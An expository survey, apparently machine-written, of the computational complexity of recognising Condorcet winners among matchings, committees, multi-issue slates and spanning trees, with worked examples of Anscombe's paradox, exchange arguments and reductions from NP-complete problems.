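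Under one-edge approval, loyal voters are harder to lose because they approve any matching that contains at least one edge they list. Boehmer and Dierking instead start from a 3-SAT formula with n variables and construct a matching M that all voters but one approve. As in their earlier proof, each variable has a star, and one edge of it can represent "true" or "false". Another star has edges c₁, c₂ and c₃. Every clause voter lists c₁, except for one who lists c₃, and 2n control voters list c₂. A matching without c₂ can satisfy all the control voters only if it contains, from every variable's star, an edge that two of them list, which leaves no star free to represent a truth value. M consists of such an edge from each variable's star, together with c₁.

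A rival beats M only if every voter approves it. A rival without c₂ would have to satisfy all the clause voters through c₁ or c₃, and neither edge does. A rival that beats M must therefore contain c₂ and satisfy the clause voters through its truth values, which then satisfy the formula. For the strong version, all the clause voters list c₁. M then has unanimous approval, and only a satisfying assignment produces a rival that ties with it.

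### Committees that represent the most voters

When a group elects a committee under one-edge approval, each voter is content with one approved member. The lemma then implies that the weak Condorcet winners in Fishburn's sense are exactly the winning committees of the approval version of the *Chamberlin–Courant rule*. This version elects the committee that gives the most voters at least one member they approve. John Chamberlin and Paul Courant proposed the rule in 1983 as a method of representation.

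*On the complexity of Winner Verification and Candidate Winner* (Sonar, Dey and Misra, 2020) proves that testing whether a given committee wins under this rule is coNP-complete. The previous section's election with k dummy candidates, k voters for each edge and one extra voter gives a short proof.

The committee of all k dummies satisfies everyone except the extra voter, so only a committee that satisfies everyone can beat it. As before, such a committee must contain an endpoint of every edge, so the committee of dummies is a weak Condorcet winner exactly when no k vertices cover all the edges. For a triangle with one seat, the dummy satisfies three of the four voters. Two of the vertices each satisfy three as well, so the dummy is a weak winner but not a strong one.

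As with testing Pareto optimality, there is probably no fixed-parameter algorithm for small committees. *The Complexity of Learning Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2021) proves that the test is coW[1]-hard when the parameter is the committee size.

### Is there only one winner?

A strong Condorcet winner exists under approval utilities only if a single outcome has the most approvals. Boehmer and Dierking prove that deciding this is coNP-hard for matchings in all their approval models.

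The construction with loyal voters needs one addition here, because a rival that beats M might be the only best outcome and therefore a strong winner itself. For κ = 0, the proof adds two adjacent edges, a and b, that touch no other edges, and two voters, one who wants only a and one who wants only b. The k loyal voters also put a on their ballots. Every matching of original edges now has a version with a and a version with b, and both get the same number of approvals. If some matching in G has k or more approvals, the best outcomes tie and there is no strong winner. Otherwise, M together with a has k + 1 approvals and every other matching has at most k.

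Janeczko and Faliszewski (2023), in *Ties in Multiwinner Approval Voting*, give a compact proof for committees by reducing from Independent Set, the problem of deciding whether a graph has k vertices with no two adjacent. They add k new vertices to the graph, each joined to every old vertex but not to the other new ones. The candidates are all the vertices, old and new, and there are k seats. For each edge, one voter approves its two endpoints. Extra voters, who each approve a single candidate, bring every candidate up to the same number of approvals, δ.

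A committee with no two neighbours satisfies δ · k voters, because no voter approves two of its members. Any other committee satisfies fewer, because the voter for an edge between two members approves both. The k new candidates form a committee with no two neighbours. Any committee that mixes old and new candidates contains neighbours, so a second committee with no two neighbours exists exactly when the old graph has k vertices with no two neighbours among them.

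In the ring of five again, with three seats, there are 20 voters, and the three new candidates satisfy 15 of them. Any three vertices of the ring include two neighbours, so each of the other 55 committees satisfies at most 14 voters, and the three new candidates are a strong Condorcet winner. With two seats, there are again 20 voters, but five pairs from the ring tie with the pair of new candidates, each satisfying 10 voters.

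Ties also occur outside such constructions. Janeczko and Faliszewski measured how often ties arise under several committee rules, in synthetic elections and in ones based on real data, and found them quite frequent in elections of moderate size.

### Eleven questions for a thousand voters

For general utilities, the obvious upper bound on deciding whether a Condorcet winner exists is Σ₂ᵖ. With approval utilities, the strong version needs far less. A computer with an NP oracle can proceed as follows:

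1. Find the highest number of approvals by binary search, with questions of the form "Does some outcome have at least t approvals?"
2. Ask whether two different outcomes both have that number.

A "yes" in the second step can be verified with a pair of outcomes, so this is also an NP question. If the answer is no, there is a strong Condorcet winner. With 1,000 voters, the search takes ten questions and the second step adds one, for a total of eleven.

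The problem therefore belongs to Θ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with a logarithmic number of NP questions. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021), which studies another voting rule, lists an equivalent definition in which the algorithm may ask many more questions but must submit them all at once. Here it could ask, for every t, whether at least one outcome has at least t approvals and whether at least two do. It would then check whether two outcomes reach the highest t that any outcome reaches.

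Few questions are needed because approval counts are small numbers. Deineko, Klinz and Woeginger (2013) use the same two steps in *Uniqueness in quadratic and hyperbolic 0-1 programming problems*, for optimisation problems whose values can have many digits. Their binary search needs about as many questions as the value has binary digits, and they prove that the uniqueness problem is complete for Δ₂ᵖ, the larger class that allows polynomially many questions. For a shareholder vote with a billion shares, the binary search would need about thirty questions.

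Deciding whether there is a strong winner is probably not in coNP. Two tied outcomes do not prove that there is no strong winner, since a third might beat both. One must also show that no better outcome exists, which has no obvious short proof, as Deineko and colleagues point out for their own problems. Janeczko and Faliszewski conjecture that the committee version is not in coNP.

The question of whether it is among the hardest problems in Θ₂ᵖ dates to the early 1980s, when Christos Papadimitriou and Stathis Zachos asked the same about deciding whether a graph has a unique largest *clique*, a set of vertices that are all neighbours of one another. Buhrman and Thierauf, in *The Complexity of Generating and Checking Proofs of Membership*, show that the clique problem is equivalent to deciding whether one truth assignment satisfies strictly more clauses of a formula than any other. If each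 clause is a voter and each variable a yes-no issue, such an assignment is a strong Condorcet winner among complete slates, when voters may leave issues blank and approve any slate that contains at least one of their positions.

Buhrman and Thierauf left open whether deciding if a strong winner exists is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, but gave evidence that it is not. If there is a strong winner, a computer can reconstruct it from questions submitted all at once, by asking for each t and each issue whether a slate with at least t approvals says "yes" on that issue. Only one slate reaches the highest t, so the answers for that t give the winner's position on every issue. The winner is then a proof, checkable by a coNP test, that a strong winner exists. If the problem were complete for Θ₂ᵖ, every problem in NP would have proofs that can be found and checked this way. Buhrman and Thierauf construct an artificial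 oracle relative to which some NP problems have no such proofs.

Other questions about the set of winners are known to be complete for the class:

| Question about the weak Condorcet winners | Setting | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Is there only one? | complete slates, one-edge approval | coNP-hard and in Θ₂ᵖ |
| Do they all have the same approvers? | complete slates, one-edge approval | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
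| Does some voter approve all of them? | matchings, κ = 0 | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a given candidate belong to at least one of them? | committees, one-edge approval | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |

The second row restates a theorem by Jim Kadin on formulas, which Buhrman and Thierauf cite. The third follows from *The Gallai Vertex Problem is Θ₂ᵖ-Complete* (2026), which proves that deciding whether some vertex lies in every largest clique is Θ₂ᵖ-complete. In the earlier construction for κ = 0, the voters whom a best matching satisfies form a largest set of vertices in which no two are neighbours. Swapping neighbours and non-neighbours turns such a set into a largest clique. The last row is a result of Sonar and colleagues.

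With richer utilities, deciding whether a weak Condorcet winner exists can be harder than deciding whether a strong one does. Gilboa, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity of Unambiguous Problems in Σ₂ᵖ*, discuss games in which people split into groups and each person adds up how much they value the others in their group. Deciding whether some partition loses no majority vote is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Deciding whether one wins every majority vote is easier because there can be at most one such partition, and a randomized algorithm needs only polynomially many NP queries. But if voters' utilities can be given by arbitrary circuits, deciding whether a strong winner exists is Δ₂ᵖ-complete even with a single voter.

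## Does deciding each issue by majority produce a Condorcet winner?

Under overlap utility, unlike in the approval models, majority votes can form cycles. Slates of yes-no issues are the simplest case because any combination of positions is feasible. Suppose each voter has a position on every issue and prefers whichever proposal agrees with them on more issues. The natural choice is the issue-wise majority, which takes the majority position on each issue. It has the highest total agreement with the voters, so it is strongly Pareto optimal, but it can still lose a majority vote to another proposal.

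### A majority for each part and against the whole

Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, start from this example with five voters and three issues:

| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Agreements with all-yes | Agreements with all-no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | no | yes | no | 1 | 2 |
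| 3 | no | no | yes | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | 3 | 0 |

Each issue passes by three votes to two, so the issue-wise majority is all-yes. But voters 1, 2 and 3 each agree with all-no on two issues, so all-no beats all-yes by three votes to two.

This is *Anscombe's paradox*, in which the issue-wise majority loses to its exact opposite. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described it in 1976 as a majority of voters being on the losing side of a majority of the issues. *Ostrogorski's paradox* is the broader case in which the issue-wise majority loses to some proposal, not necessarily its opposite. Mbih and Valeu (2016) trace that name to a 1902 work by Moisey Ostrogorski, a Russian political scientist who studied parties. In the party version, described in Grandi's *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), people vote for a party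 exactly when they agree with it on most issues. With the votes in the table, a party that takes the majority side of every issue loses the election.

Adding a fourth issue on which all five voters say yes shows that Ostrogorski's paradox can occur without Anscombe's. Voters 1, 2 and 3 agree with all-yes on two issues and with all-no on two, so they abstain, and all-yes beats all-no by two votes to none. But all-yes still loses by three votes to two to the proposal that says no on the first three issues and yes on the fourth. When two proposals agree on an issue, that issue cannot affect any voter's choice between them. Baharav and colleagues use this to prove that Ostrogorski's paradox occurs exactly when Anscombe's occurs on some subset of the issues.

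### Only the issue-wise majority can win

Suppose a proposal takes the minority position on some issue. Reversing only that position produces a proposal that agrees with every voter in the majority on one more issue and with every voter in the minority on one fewer, so it beats the original in a pairwise vote. Any Condorcet winner, even a weak one, must therefore be an issue-wise majority.

With an odd number of voters, there is only one such proposal. In the table it is all-yes, which loses to all-no, so that election has no Condorcet winner. With an even number of voters, each tied issue doubles the number of such proposals. A tied issue also rules out a strong Condorcet winner, because every proposal ties with the one that differs from it only on that issue.

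Baharav and colleagues credit this observation to a 2006 paper by Gilbert Laffond and Jean Lainé, but Kadane had already proved it in *On division of the question* (1972), after James Crook and Charles Goetz conjectured it. Kadane's version covers issues with more than two options and assumes only that a voter's preference on one issue does not depend on the others.

Kadane also described what happens when there is no Condorcet winner. The issue-wise majority then belongs to the smallest group of proposals in which every member beats every proposal outside the group. Reversing any member's minority positions one at a time leads to the issue-wise majority. Each new proposal beats the one before, and nothing outside the group can beat a member, so every proposal along the way belongs to the group. Membership does little to recommend the issue-wise majority, however, because the group can contain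 every possible proposal, as it does in the five-voter example. There, yes-no-no beats all-no, yes-yes-no beats yes-no-no, all-yes beats yes-yes-no, and all-no beats all-yes. Renumbering the issues gives cycles through the other four proposals.

A parliamentary rule called *division of the question* can break the cycle. Under this rule, the assembly votes separately on the parts of a motion that deal with different subjects. Kadane proved that if a chair always applies the rule to amendments, the issue-wise majority is the only proposal that defeats every amendment. In the example, a motion to replace all-yes with all-no would become three amendments, each failing three votes to two.

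Kadane thought this might explain how American states voted on new constitutions between 1967 and 1969. Five states put the whole revision to voters as one package, and all five packages failed. Four other states split theirs into a total of 37 parts, of which 35 passed. If most voters favour reform but each article has a few vehement opponents, the opponents of different articles can combine against a package. The five voters in the table would likewise pass each article and reject the package. But nine states is a small sample, and the formats were not assigned at random, so the packages may have failed for other reasons.

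### Testing the one candidate is still hard

With an odd number of voters, a Condorcet winner exists exactly when the issue-wise majority outcome is one. Deciding whether one exists is therefore in coNP, since a single outcome that beats the issue-wise majority proves that there is no Condorcet winner.

Baharav and colleagues prove that checking whether the one candidate is a Condorcet winner is coNP-hard, even when all issues count equally and the number of voters is odd. This settles a question that Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023) left open in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*. The proof first shows that detecting a rival that everybody prefers is hard, then reduces that problem to detecting a rival that a majority prefers.

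A rival that every voter prefers to the all-yes proposal exists exactly when there is a set of issues of which every voter rejects more than half. This holds in any election, even if all-yes is not the issue-wise majority. If D is the set of issues on which a rival says no, the rival differs from all-yes only on D, so a voter prefers the rival exactly when they reject more than half of the issues in D.

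Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2022), in *Complexity of Deliberative Coalition Formation*, proved this problem NP-complete. Baharav and colleagues give a shorter proof from Exact Cover by 3-Sets, a standard NP-complete problem. Its input is a set of 3s elements and a list of triples of them, and the question is whether some s of the triples contain every element exactly once. The election looks like this:

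- There is one issue for each triple, and there are s − 1 dummy issues.
- Each element has a voter, who says no on the triples that contain the element and on all the dummies, and yes on the other triples.
- One extra voter says no on every triple and yes on every dummy.

Here is the election for six elements and the triples {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {3,4,5}, so that s = 2 and there is one dummy:

| Voter | {1,2,3} | {4,5,6} | {3,4,5} | Dummy |
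|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements 1 and 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Element 3 | no | yes | no | no |
| Elements 4 and 5 | yes | no | no | no |
| Element 6 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Extra voter | no | no | no | yes |

The triples {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} form an exact cover. Let D consist of these two issues and the dummy. Each of the seven voters says no on two of the three issues in D, so all seven prefer the rival to all-yes. In general, an exact cover together with the dummies gives 2s − 1 issues, and every voter says no on s of them.

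Conversely, suppose every voter rejects more than half of a set D that contains a triples and b dummies. For the extra voter, this means a > b. A voter whose element lies in c of the chosen triples rejects b + c issues and accepts a − c, so 2c > a − b. Since a − b is at least 1, c is at least 1 for every element. The chosen triples therefore cover all the elements, so a is at least s. We can assume that some element lies in only one triple, because adding three new elements and a triple of them does not change whether an exact cover exists. For that element c = 1, so a − b is less than 2 and b = a − 1. There are only s − 1 dummies, so a is at most s. Exactly s triples then cover all 3s elements, so they cannot overlap.

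**From unanimous defeat to majority defeat.** So far the proof establishes nothing about issue-wise majorities. The issue-wise majority outcome has the highest total agreement with voters, and a rival that everyone prefers to all-yes has higher total agreement than all-yes. If such a rival exists, all-yes is therefore not the issue-wise majority. In the table, for example, most voters reject {1,2,3}.

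Now add n − 1 loyal voters, who say yes on every issue, to the n original ones. This changes two things.

1. All-yes becomes the issue-wise majority. If all n original voters reject some issue, a unanimous rival obviously exists and there is nothing left to decide. Otherwise each issue has at least one original supporter, which with the loyal voters makes at least n out of 2n − 1.
2. Every rival now starts with n − 1 votes against it, because all-yes is the loyal voters' ideal and they strictly prefer it to anything else. To win, the rival needs at least n votes, and only the n original voters can supply them. It therefore wins exactly when all of them prefer it.

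This proof needs exactly n − 1 loyal voters, because with n − 2 a rival could win even if one original voter were indifferent, and with n a rival that every original voter prefers would only tie. The proof for strong Condorcet winners needs that tie.

In the example, six loyal voters bring the electorate to 13. Every issue then has a majority for yes, the narrowest being 7 to 6 on the dummy issue, but all-yes loses 7 to 6 to the rival built from the exact cover. Replacing the triple {4,5,6} with {3,5,6} leaves no exact cover, and all-yes is then the Condorcet winner.

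The second step works for outcomes of any structure, not only for yes-no issues. Given an outcome X, we add n − 1 voters who strictly prefer X to every other outcome. A rival then beats X only if all n original voters strictly prefer the rival, so X is a weak Condorcet winner exactly when it was weakly Pareto optimal for the original voters. Testing whether an outcome is such a winner is therefore at least as hard as testing weak Pareto optimality, provided voters can submit ballots that rank X strictly first. Boehmer and Dierking use the same idea for matchings, where it takes more care because a voter whose ideal is {a} is indifferent between {a} and {a, c}. For slates, deciding whether a Condorcet winner exists is also hard, because only the issue-wise majority can be one.

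### Shared and personal weights

Issues are rarely equally important. Under *shared weights*, each issue has one positive weight that applies to all voters, and a voter prefers the proposal that agrees with them on the greater total weight. Switching a proposal from the minority to the majority position on an issue still benefits the majority on that issue, so the issue-by-issue majority proposal remains the only possible Condorcet winner. Testing whether it is one remains hard, because equal weights are a special case of shared weights.

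Under *personal weights*, each voter divides a total weight of 1 among the issues as they like. The answer now depends on how the group counts a majority. Baharav and colleagues count by weight, so the majority position on an issue is the one whose supporters place more weight on that issue in total. A Condorcet winner need not be an issue-wise majority in this sense. Here is a small case on the pattern of one of theirs, with two issues:

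- two voters say yes on both issues and put weight 0.9 on issue 1 and 0.1 on issue 2;
- three voters say no on issue 1 and yes on issue 2, with weights 0.55 and 0.45.

On issue 1, yes has a total weight of 1.8 and no has 1.65, so the issue-wise majority by weight is yes-yes. But every voter cares more about issue 1 than issue 2, and three of the five prefer no on issue 1. No-yes therefore beats both proposals with yes on issue 1 by three votes to two and beats no-no unanimously, so it is the strong Condorcet winner.

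If the group instead counts each voter equally, the majority on issue 1 is no, and the single-candidate result still holds. Reversing the decision on an issue benefits the voters who favor the new position, however little weight they place on that issue, and Kadane's theorem covers this case.

Issue-wise majority by heads has a worse defect, which Kadane illustrates with taxes. Three voters face three measures, each of which takes a dollar from a different voter and gives 30 cents to each of the other two. Every measure passes by two votes to one, and together they cost each voter 40 cents. All three voters would rather reject everything, so the outcome is not even weakly Pareto optimal. There is also no Condorcet winner, because the only possible one, passing all three measures, loses unanimously to rejecting them all. If votes are counted by weight, every measure fails, because the taxed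 voter puts 62.5% of their weight on it and the other two put 18.75% each. In general, the issue-wise majority by weight maximises the sum of the voters' utilities, which makes it strongly Pareto optimal.

### Proposals that a majority supports

If the issue-wise majority is not a Condorcet winner, a group may settle for a proposal that does not lose a yes-or-no vote. Suppose a voter supports a proposal if they agree with it on more than half of the issues, opposes it if they disagree on more than half, and otherwise abstains. A proposal is *majority-supported* if it has at least as many supporters as opponents, which means it does not lose to the proposal that takes the opposite position on every issue.

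Such a proposal is easy to find, because in any pair of opposite proposals at least one qualifies. It is harder to determine how far the group must depart from the issue-wise majority. *The Price of Majority Support* (Fritsch and Wattenhofer, 2022) proves that with t issues, some majority-supported proposal always agrees with the majority on at least (t + 1)/2 of them, rounded up, and that no better guarantee is possible. With three issues, the guarantee is agreement on two. In the five-voter example, yes-yes-no has four supporters and one opponent.

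The bound is tight because the example generalises. Suppose there are t issues, t voters who each say yes on only one issue, a different one for each voter, and another t − 1 voters who say yes on every issue. With nine issues there are 17 voters. If a proposal says yes on six or more issues, each of the nine single-issue voters agrees with it on at most four, so it loses to the opposite proposal by nine votes to eight.

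Constantinescu and Wattenhofer found a proof that shows why the guarantee holds. For a proposal p, let L(p) be the number of issues on which it agrees with the issue-wise majority minus the number on which it disagrees. Let Aᵥ(p) be the same difference with voter v in place of the majority. They consider all proposals with L(p) > 0.

1. The sum of Aᵥ(p) over all these proposals and all voters is at least 0. On each issue, these proposals take the majority position at least as often as the minority one, and at least as many voters hold it.
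2. Take a voter v and a proposal p in the list that v supports, and reverse p on the issues where v disagrees with the majority. This swaps the values of L and Aᵥ. Both were positive, so the new proposal is also in the list and v supports it too. Repeating the operation restores p, so it only reshuffles the proposals that v supports, and over these proposals Aᵥ and L have the same sum.
3. If v opposes p, reverse p on the issues where v agrees with the majority. This swaps the two values and changes both signs, so the new proposal is again in the list and v opposes it. Over these proposals, the sum of Aᵥ is minus the sum of L.
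4. Adding everything up, the sum of L(p) × (supporters of p − opponents of p) over the list is at least 0. Every L(p) is positive, so at least one proposal has no more opponents than supporters.

The argument shows that a suitable proposal exists without identifying one, but Constantinescu and Wattenhofer turn it into a polynomial-time algorithm that finds one. It is NP-hard to decide whether some majority-supported proposal agrees with the majority on one more issue than the guarantee, and also NP-hard to decide whether one agrees on 99% of the issues.

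A proposal could agree with the majority on more than half of the issues and still go against it on the issues with the largest majorities. Fritsch and Wattenhofer therefore also count how often a voter's position on an issue matches the proposal. In the five-voter example, all-yes has nine matches and yes-yes-no has eight. With three issues, some majority-supported proposal always has at least five sixths of the maximum number of matches. With more than a thousand issues, they found by computation that no share above about 0.79 of the maximum can be guaranteed.

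Baharav and colleagues extend the swapping argument to the case where all voters give the issues the same weights. They prove that some majority-supported proposal always agrees with the issue-wise majority on more than half of the total weight, but leave open how to find such a proposal efficiently.

With personal weights, no constant bound of this kind holds. In the earlier case with two issues, three of the five voters oppose any proposal with a yes on issue 1. A majority-supported proposal must therefore have a no on issue 1, so it can agree with the issue-wise majority only on issue 2, which has 31% of the average weight. Baharav and colleagues show that this share can be made arbitrarily small with only two different weight vectors.

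The guaranteed level of agreement with the majority on each issue depends on ℓ, the largest share of the average weight that any one issue has. The group can divide the issues into two sides of nearly equal weight and form a proposal that follows the majority on one side only. Either this proposal or its opposite has majority support. Whichever does will agree with the majority on issues holding at least (1 − ℓ)/2 of the average weight when ℓ is below one third, and at least 1 − ℓ when ℓ is above one half. If no issue has more than 10% of the weight, the guarantee is 45%. If one issue has 90%, the guarantee is only 10%, and in some elections no majority-supported proposal does better.

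### Does the hardness protect a proposal?

Baharav and colleagues see a benefit in their hardness result. If it is hard to find the proposal that defeats an issue-wise majority, the group has less reason to fear that somebody will call a vote against it. *Optimal Candidate Positioning in Multi-Issue Elections* (2025) also suggests that challenges are difficult. It proves that finding the best position against even a single opponent is NP-hard in a model where positions are points in space.

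This protection is limited, because a challenger needs only a position that wins, which may be much easier to find than the best one. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and with only twenty issues a computer can try every rival. When Anscombe's paradox occurs, the opposite of the proposal beats it, and a challenger would probably try that early on. The same hardness may also prevent the group from confirming that its proposal is safe.

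The difficulty protects only issue-wise majorities. A majority-supported compromise that departs from the majority on some issue loses to the same proposal with that position reversed, and the vote totals show which position to reverse. In the five-voter example, yes-yes-no wins four to one in a yes-or-no vote, but yes-yes-yes beats it three to two.

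## Can Condorcet winners be recognised among committees, spanning trees and matchings?

When voters decide several yes-no issues, any proposal that takes a minority position on one of them loses a majority vote to the same proposal with that position reversed. So only a proposal that sides with the majority on every issue can be a Condorcet winner. For committees and spanning trees, a group of voters can swap one member or edge for another, with much the same effect.

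Suppose that, under overlap utility, replacing part e of an outcome X with part f gives another feasible outcome. Voters whose ballots contain f but not e gain one part, those whose ballots contain e but not f lose one, and everyone else is indifferent. If w(e) is the number of voters who want e, the new outcome leads X by w(f) − w(e) votes, so X loses to it whenever f has more support than e.

Any committee member can be swapped for any outsider, so a weak Condorcet committee must consist of k candidates with the most approvals. This shortens the argument in Darmann's example with seven candidates, where four voters approve a, b and c, three approve a, d and e, and two approve a, f and g. Darmann rules out all 35 committees of three by comparing them in groups. The exchange argument leaves only {a, b, c}, since a has nine approvals, b and c have four each, and no other candidate has more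 than three. As shown earlier, that committee loses to {a, d, g}.

### Where checking a committee becomes hard

The most approved committee can still lose to a rival that differs from it in several members at once. Darmann works out when a group can check for this quickly. Each voter gives every candidate a score and prefers the committee with the higher sum. Under *t-approval* each voter gives 1 to exactly t candidates and 0 to the rest, and under *t-veto* each voter gives 0 to exactly t candidates and 1 to the rest. The results for testing whether a given committee is a Condorcet winner, weak or strong, are:

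| Scores | Complexity of the test |
|---|---|
| 1-approval, 1-veto | polynomial |
| t-approval and t-veto, for any fixed t ≥ 2 | coNP-complete |
| Borda scores, even without ties in the rankings | coNP-complete |

The line between easy and hard cases falls where voters begin to distinguish three kinds of committee. Under 1-approval, a voter's one approved candidate is either on the committee or not, so the committee that satisfies more voters wins a majority vote, as in the approval models. Each voter counts towards only one candidate, so the k most approved candidates are always a weak Condorcet winner. The same reasoning works for 1-veto, where a voter cares only whether the committee contains their one disapproved candidate. Under 2-approval, a committee may contain zero, one or two of a voter's approved candidates. If the committee changes, a voter who loses both has only one vote against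 the change, which a voter who gains one can cancel.

Darmann's proof for 2-approval exploits this difference. It amounts to a reduction from Vertex Cover on graphs in which no vertex has more than three neighbours, although Darmann phrases the problem in terms of clauses and variables. For a triangle with vertices x, y and z and two seats, the election has 35 voters:

- 14 approve the two incumbents, f₁ and f₂;
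- 18 approve a vertex and its own dummy candidate, six for each vertex;
- 3 approve the two endpoints of an edge, one for each edge.

Each incumbent has 14 approvals, each vertex has 8 and each dummy has 6, so the committee of incumbents is the only possible Condorcet winner. But {x, y} beats it by 15 votes to 14. The twelve voters who approve x or y together with a dummy prefer {x, y}, and so do the three edge voters, because every edge of the triangle touches x or y. The incumbents lose even though their total overlap with the ballots is 28, compared with 16 for {x, y}.

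With four vertices, all joined to one another, the same construction gives the incumbents 17 voters. Two vertices touch only five of the six edges, so {x, y} gets 12 + 5 = 17 votes and ties. No other rival does better, so the incumbents are a weak Condorcet winner. In general, they lose exactly when k vertices cover the graph. For larger committees, each pair of incumbents has its own group of loyal voters, so at least k − 1 groups vote against any rival that drops even one incumbent. Adding one more loyal voter adapts the proof to strong winners. To extend the result from two approvals per voter to t, Darmann adds t − 2 candidates whom everybody approves and t − 2 seats for them.

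The proof for Borda scores uses the padding idea from the previous section, with just enough loyal voters that a rival committee wins only if all the other voters prefer it. These other voters include one for each edge, who ranks the edge's two endpoints first. The committee being tested contains none of the vertices. The remaining voters all rank the same group of its members at the top, in rotated order, so that each of these members is somebody's first choice. A rival that drops one of them loses a vote it needs. It can therefore change only the other k seats, and the edge voters all prefer it only if the k new members include an endpoint of every edge.

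Darmann left one case open, in which each voter gives 2 points to a single favourite, 0 to a single least favourite, and 1 to everyone else.

### Members one by one, or the committee as a whole

A group can check Gehrlein's member-by-member criterion with k(m − k) majority votes, one between each committee member and each non-member, where k is the committee size and m is the number of candidates. The weak form of the criterion also accepts ties. In the triangle election, the incumbents pass because each beats every vertex by 14 votes to 8. They fail Fishburn's test because the pair {x, y} beats the incumbent pair.

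The right criterion depends on what the committee is for. Aziz, Elkind and colleagues (2017), in *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections*, recommend Gehrlein's for shortlists, whose members need not work together. They see Fishburn's as natural for small working groups but do not pursue it, because a voter who cares how people work together will not rank committees by adding up scores for individuals. This is a fair objection to the additive model, and it applies to trees and matchings too.

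A *Condorcet winning set* has a different aim again, which is to represent voters. For each candidate outside the set, a majority of voters each prefer at least one member to that candidate. *A Few Good Choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) proves that some set of five candidates always qualifies, a guarantee the other two criteria lack. Two candidates are not always enough, and nobody knows whether three are. Epoch AI's *Condorcet Winning Sets* lists building an election that needs four as an unsolved problem.

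### A strong winner has only one place to hide

By the exchange argument, a group can find out whether any strong Condorcet committee exists by testing a single committee. If two committees tie for the most approvals in total, each has a member with exactly as much support as some outsider. Swapping that member for the outsider produces a committee that ties with the original, so neither of the two committees is a strong winner. A strong Condorcet committee must therefore be the only committee with the highest total. The group can take any k candidates with the most approvals and test that committee. If it isn't a strong winner, none exists, and a single rival that beats or ties it proves this. Strong existence is therefore in coNP, and Darmann concludes that it is coNP-complete under approval voting.

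The same reasoning covers Borda scores and any other scores that voters add up. Replacing member c with outsider d changes a voter's total by the difference between their scores for d and c, so the voter favours the change exactly when they rank d above c. In a strong Condorcet committee, every member must therefore beat every non-member in a majority vote, which is the strong form of Gehrlein's criterion. There can be only one such committee of a given size, because two different ones would each contain a member the other lacks, and those two members would have to beat each other.

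The only committee that can qualify is also easy to find. Each member of a qualifying committee beats all m − k outsiders, while an outsider beats no member and so at most the m − k − 1 other outsiders. It is therefore enough to test the committee made up of the k candidates who win the most pairwise votes. Darmann suspected that in general both existence problems are at least as hard as every problem in DP, the class of questions that combine one NP question with one coNP question. For strong existence, this argument shows that this can be true only if NP = coNP.

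### Every committee tied, and only five winners

Deciding whether a weak Condorcet committee exists is harder to classify, because ties no longer disqualify a committee. Darmann proves that the problem is coNP-hard under 2-approval, since the incumbents in the earlier construction are the only committee that could win. Darmann also proves that it is NP-hard, using a construction in which all committees have the same total number of approvals.

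For example, suppose there are ten candidates, named after the ten pairs of letters from A to E. For every two candidates whose names share no letter, one voter approves just those two. There are then 15 voters, and each candidate has three approvals. Every committee of k therefore has 3k approvals in total, so the exchange argument eliminates nobody.

With four seats, take the committee AB, AC, AD and AE. All four names contain A, so no voter approves two of them, and twelve voters approve exactly one. This committee never loses to a rival committee. Any voter who is worse off under the rival goes from one approved member to none, and so loses exactly one. The rival has the same total number of approvals, so total losses equal total gains. Each voter who gains gets at least one more approved member, so at least as many voters lose as gain.

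With five seats, every committee loses to some other committee. Any five pairs include two with no letter in common, so some voter approves both of those members. The five outsiders always include two whose names share a letter, and these two can replace them. Six voters approve a newcomer, but only five approve a departing member, because one voter approves both departing members. A voter who approves one newcomer and one departing member is indifferent, which lowers both counts by one, so the new committee still wins by one vote.

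In the four-seat election, the same replacement defeats every committee in which some voter approves two members. Of the 210 committees, which all have the same total, this leaves five weak winners, one for each letter. These five tie with one another, so none is a strong winner.

Darmann's general proof starts from a graph in which every vertex has three neighbours. A weak Condorcet committee exists exactly when the graph has k vertices with no two adjacent, and deciding that is NP-complete. A problem that is both NP-hard and coNP-hard is in neither NP nor coNP unless NP = coNP. The strong and weak versions of Gehrlein's criterion differ in the same way. Aziz, Elkind and colleagues prove that deciding whether a strongly stable committee of a given size exists takes polynomial time, while deciding whether a weakly stable one exists is NP-complete.

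### Spanning trees

In *It is difficult to tell if there is a Condorcet spanning tree*, Darmann (2016) considers voters with overlap utility who each propose a whole network. The example is European Union member states that trust different neighbours and must agree on the layout of a gas pipeline or a secure communication link.

A tree allows fewer exchanges than a committee, because removing an edge disconnects the tree and only some edges reconnect it, but there are still enough exchanges to limit the search. Let T be any spanning tree, and let T\* be a tree with the highest total support, chosen to share as many edges with T as possible. Suppose T and T\* differ.

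1. Take an edge e that is in T but not in T\*. Removing it splits T into two halves.
2. T\* connects the endpoints of e by some path, and this path must cross from one half to the other along an edge f. Since e was the only edge of T between the halves, f is not in T.
3. Both T with f in place of e and T\* with e in place of f are spanning trees.
4. The second of these shares one more edge with T than T\* does. By the choice of T\*, it cannot also have the highest total, so w(f) > w(e).
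5. Replacing e with f in T therefore produces a tree that beats T.

A weak Condorcet tree must then be a maximum spanning tree, where each edge's weight is the number of voters who want it. Kruskal's algorithm finds a maximum spanning tree quickly. If there are two maximum trees, neither is a strong winner. When we apply the first three steps to them, neither exchange can raise the total weight, because it is already the highest possible. So w(e) = w(f), and the exchange gives a tie.

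To find a strong winner, if one exists, the group can therefore compute one maximum spanning tree and test it, as with committees. Darmann proves that deciding whether a winner exists is coNP-hard for both weak and strong winners, and leaves the exact complexity open. For strong winners the problem is coNP-complete, because testing that one tree is in coNP.

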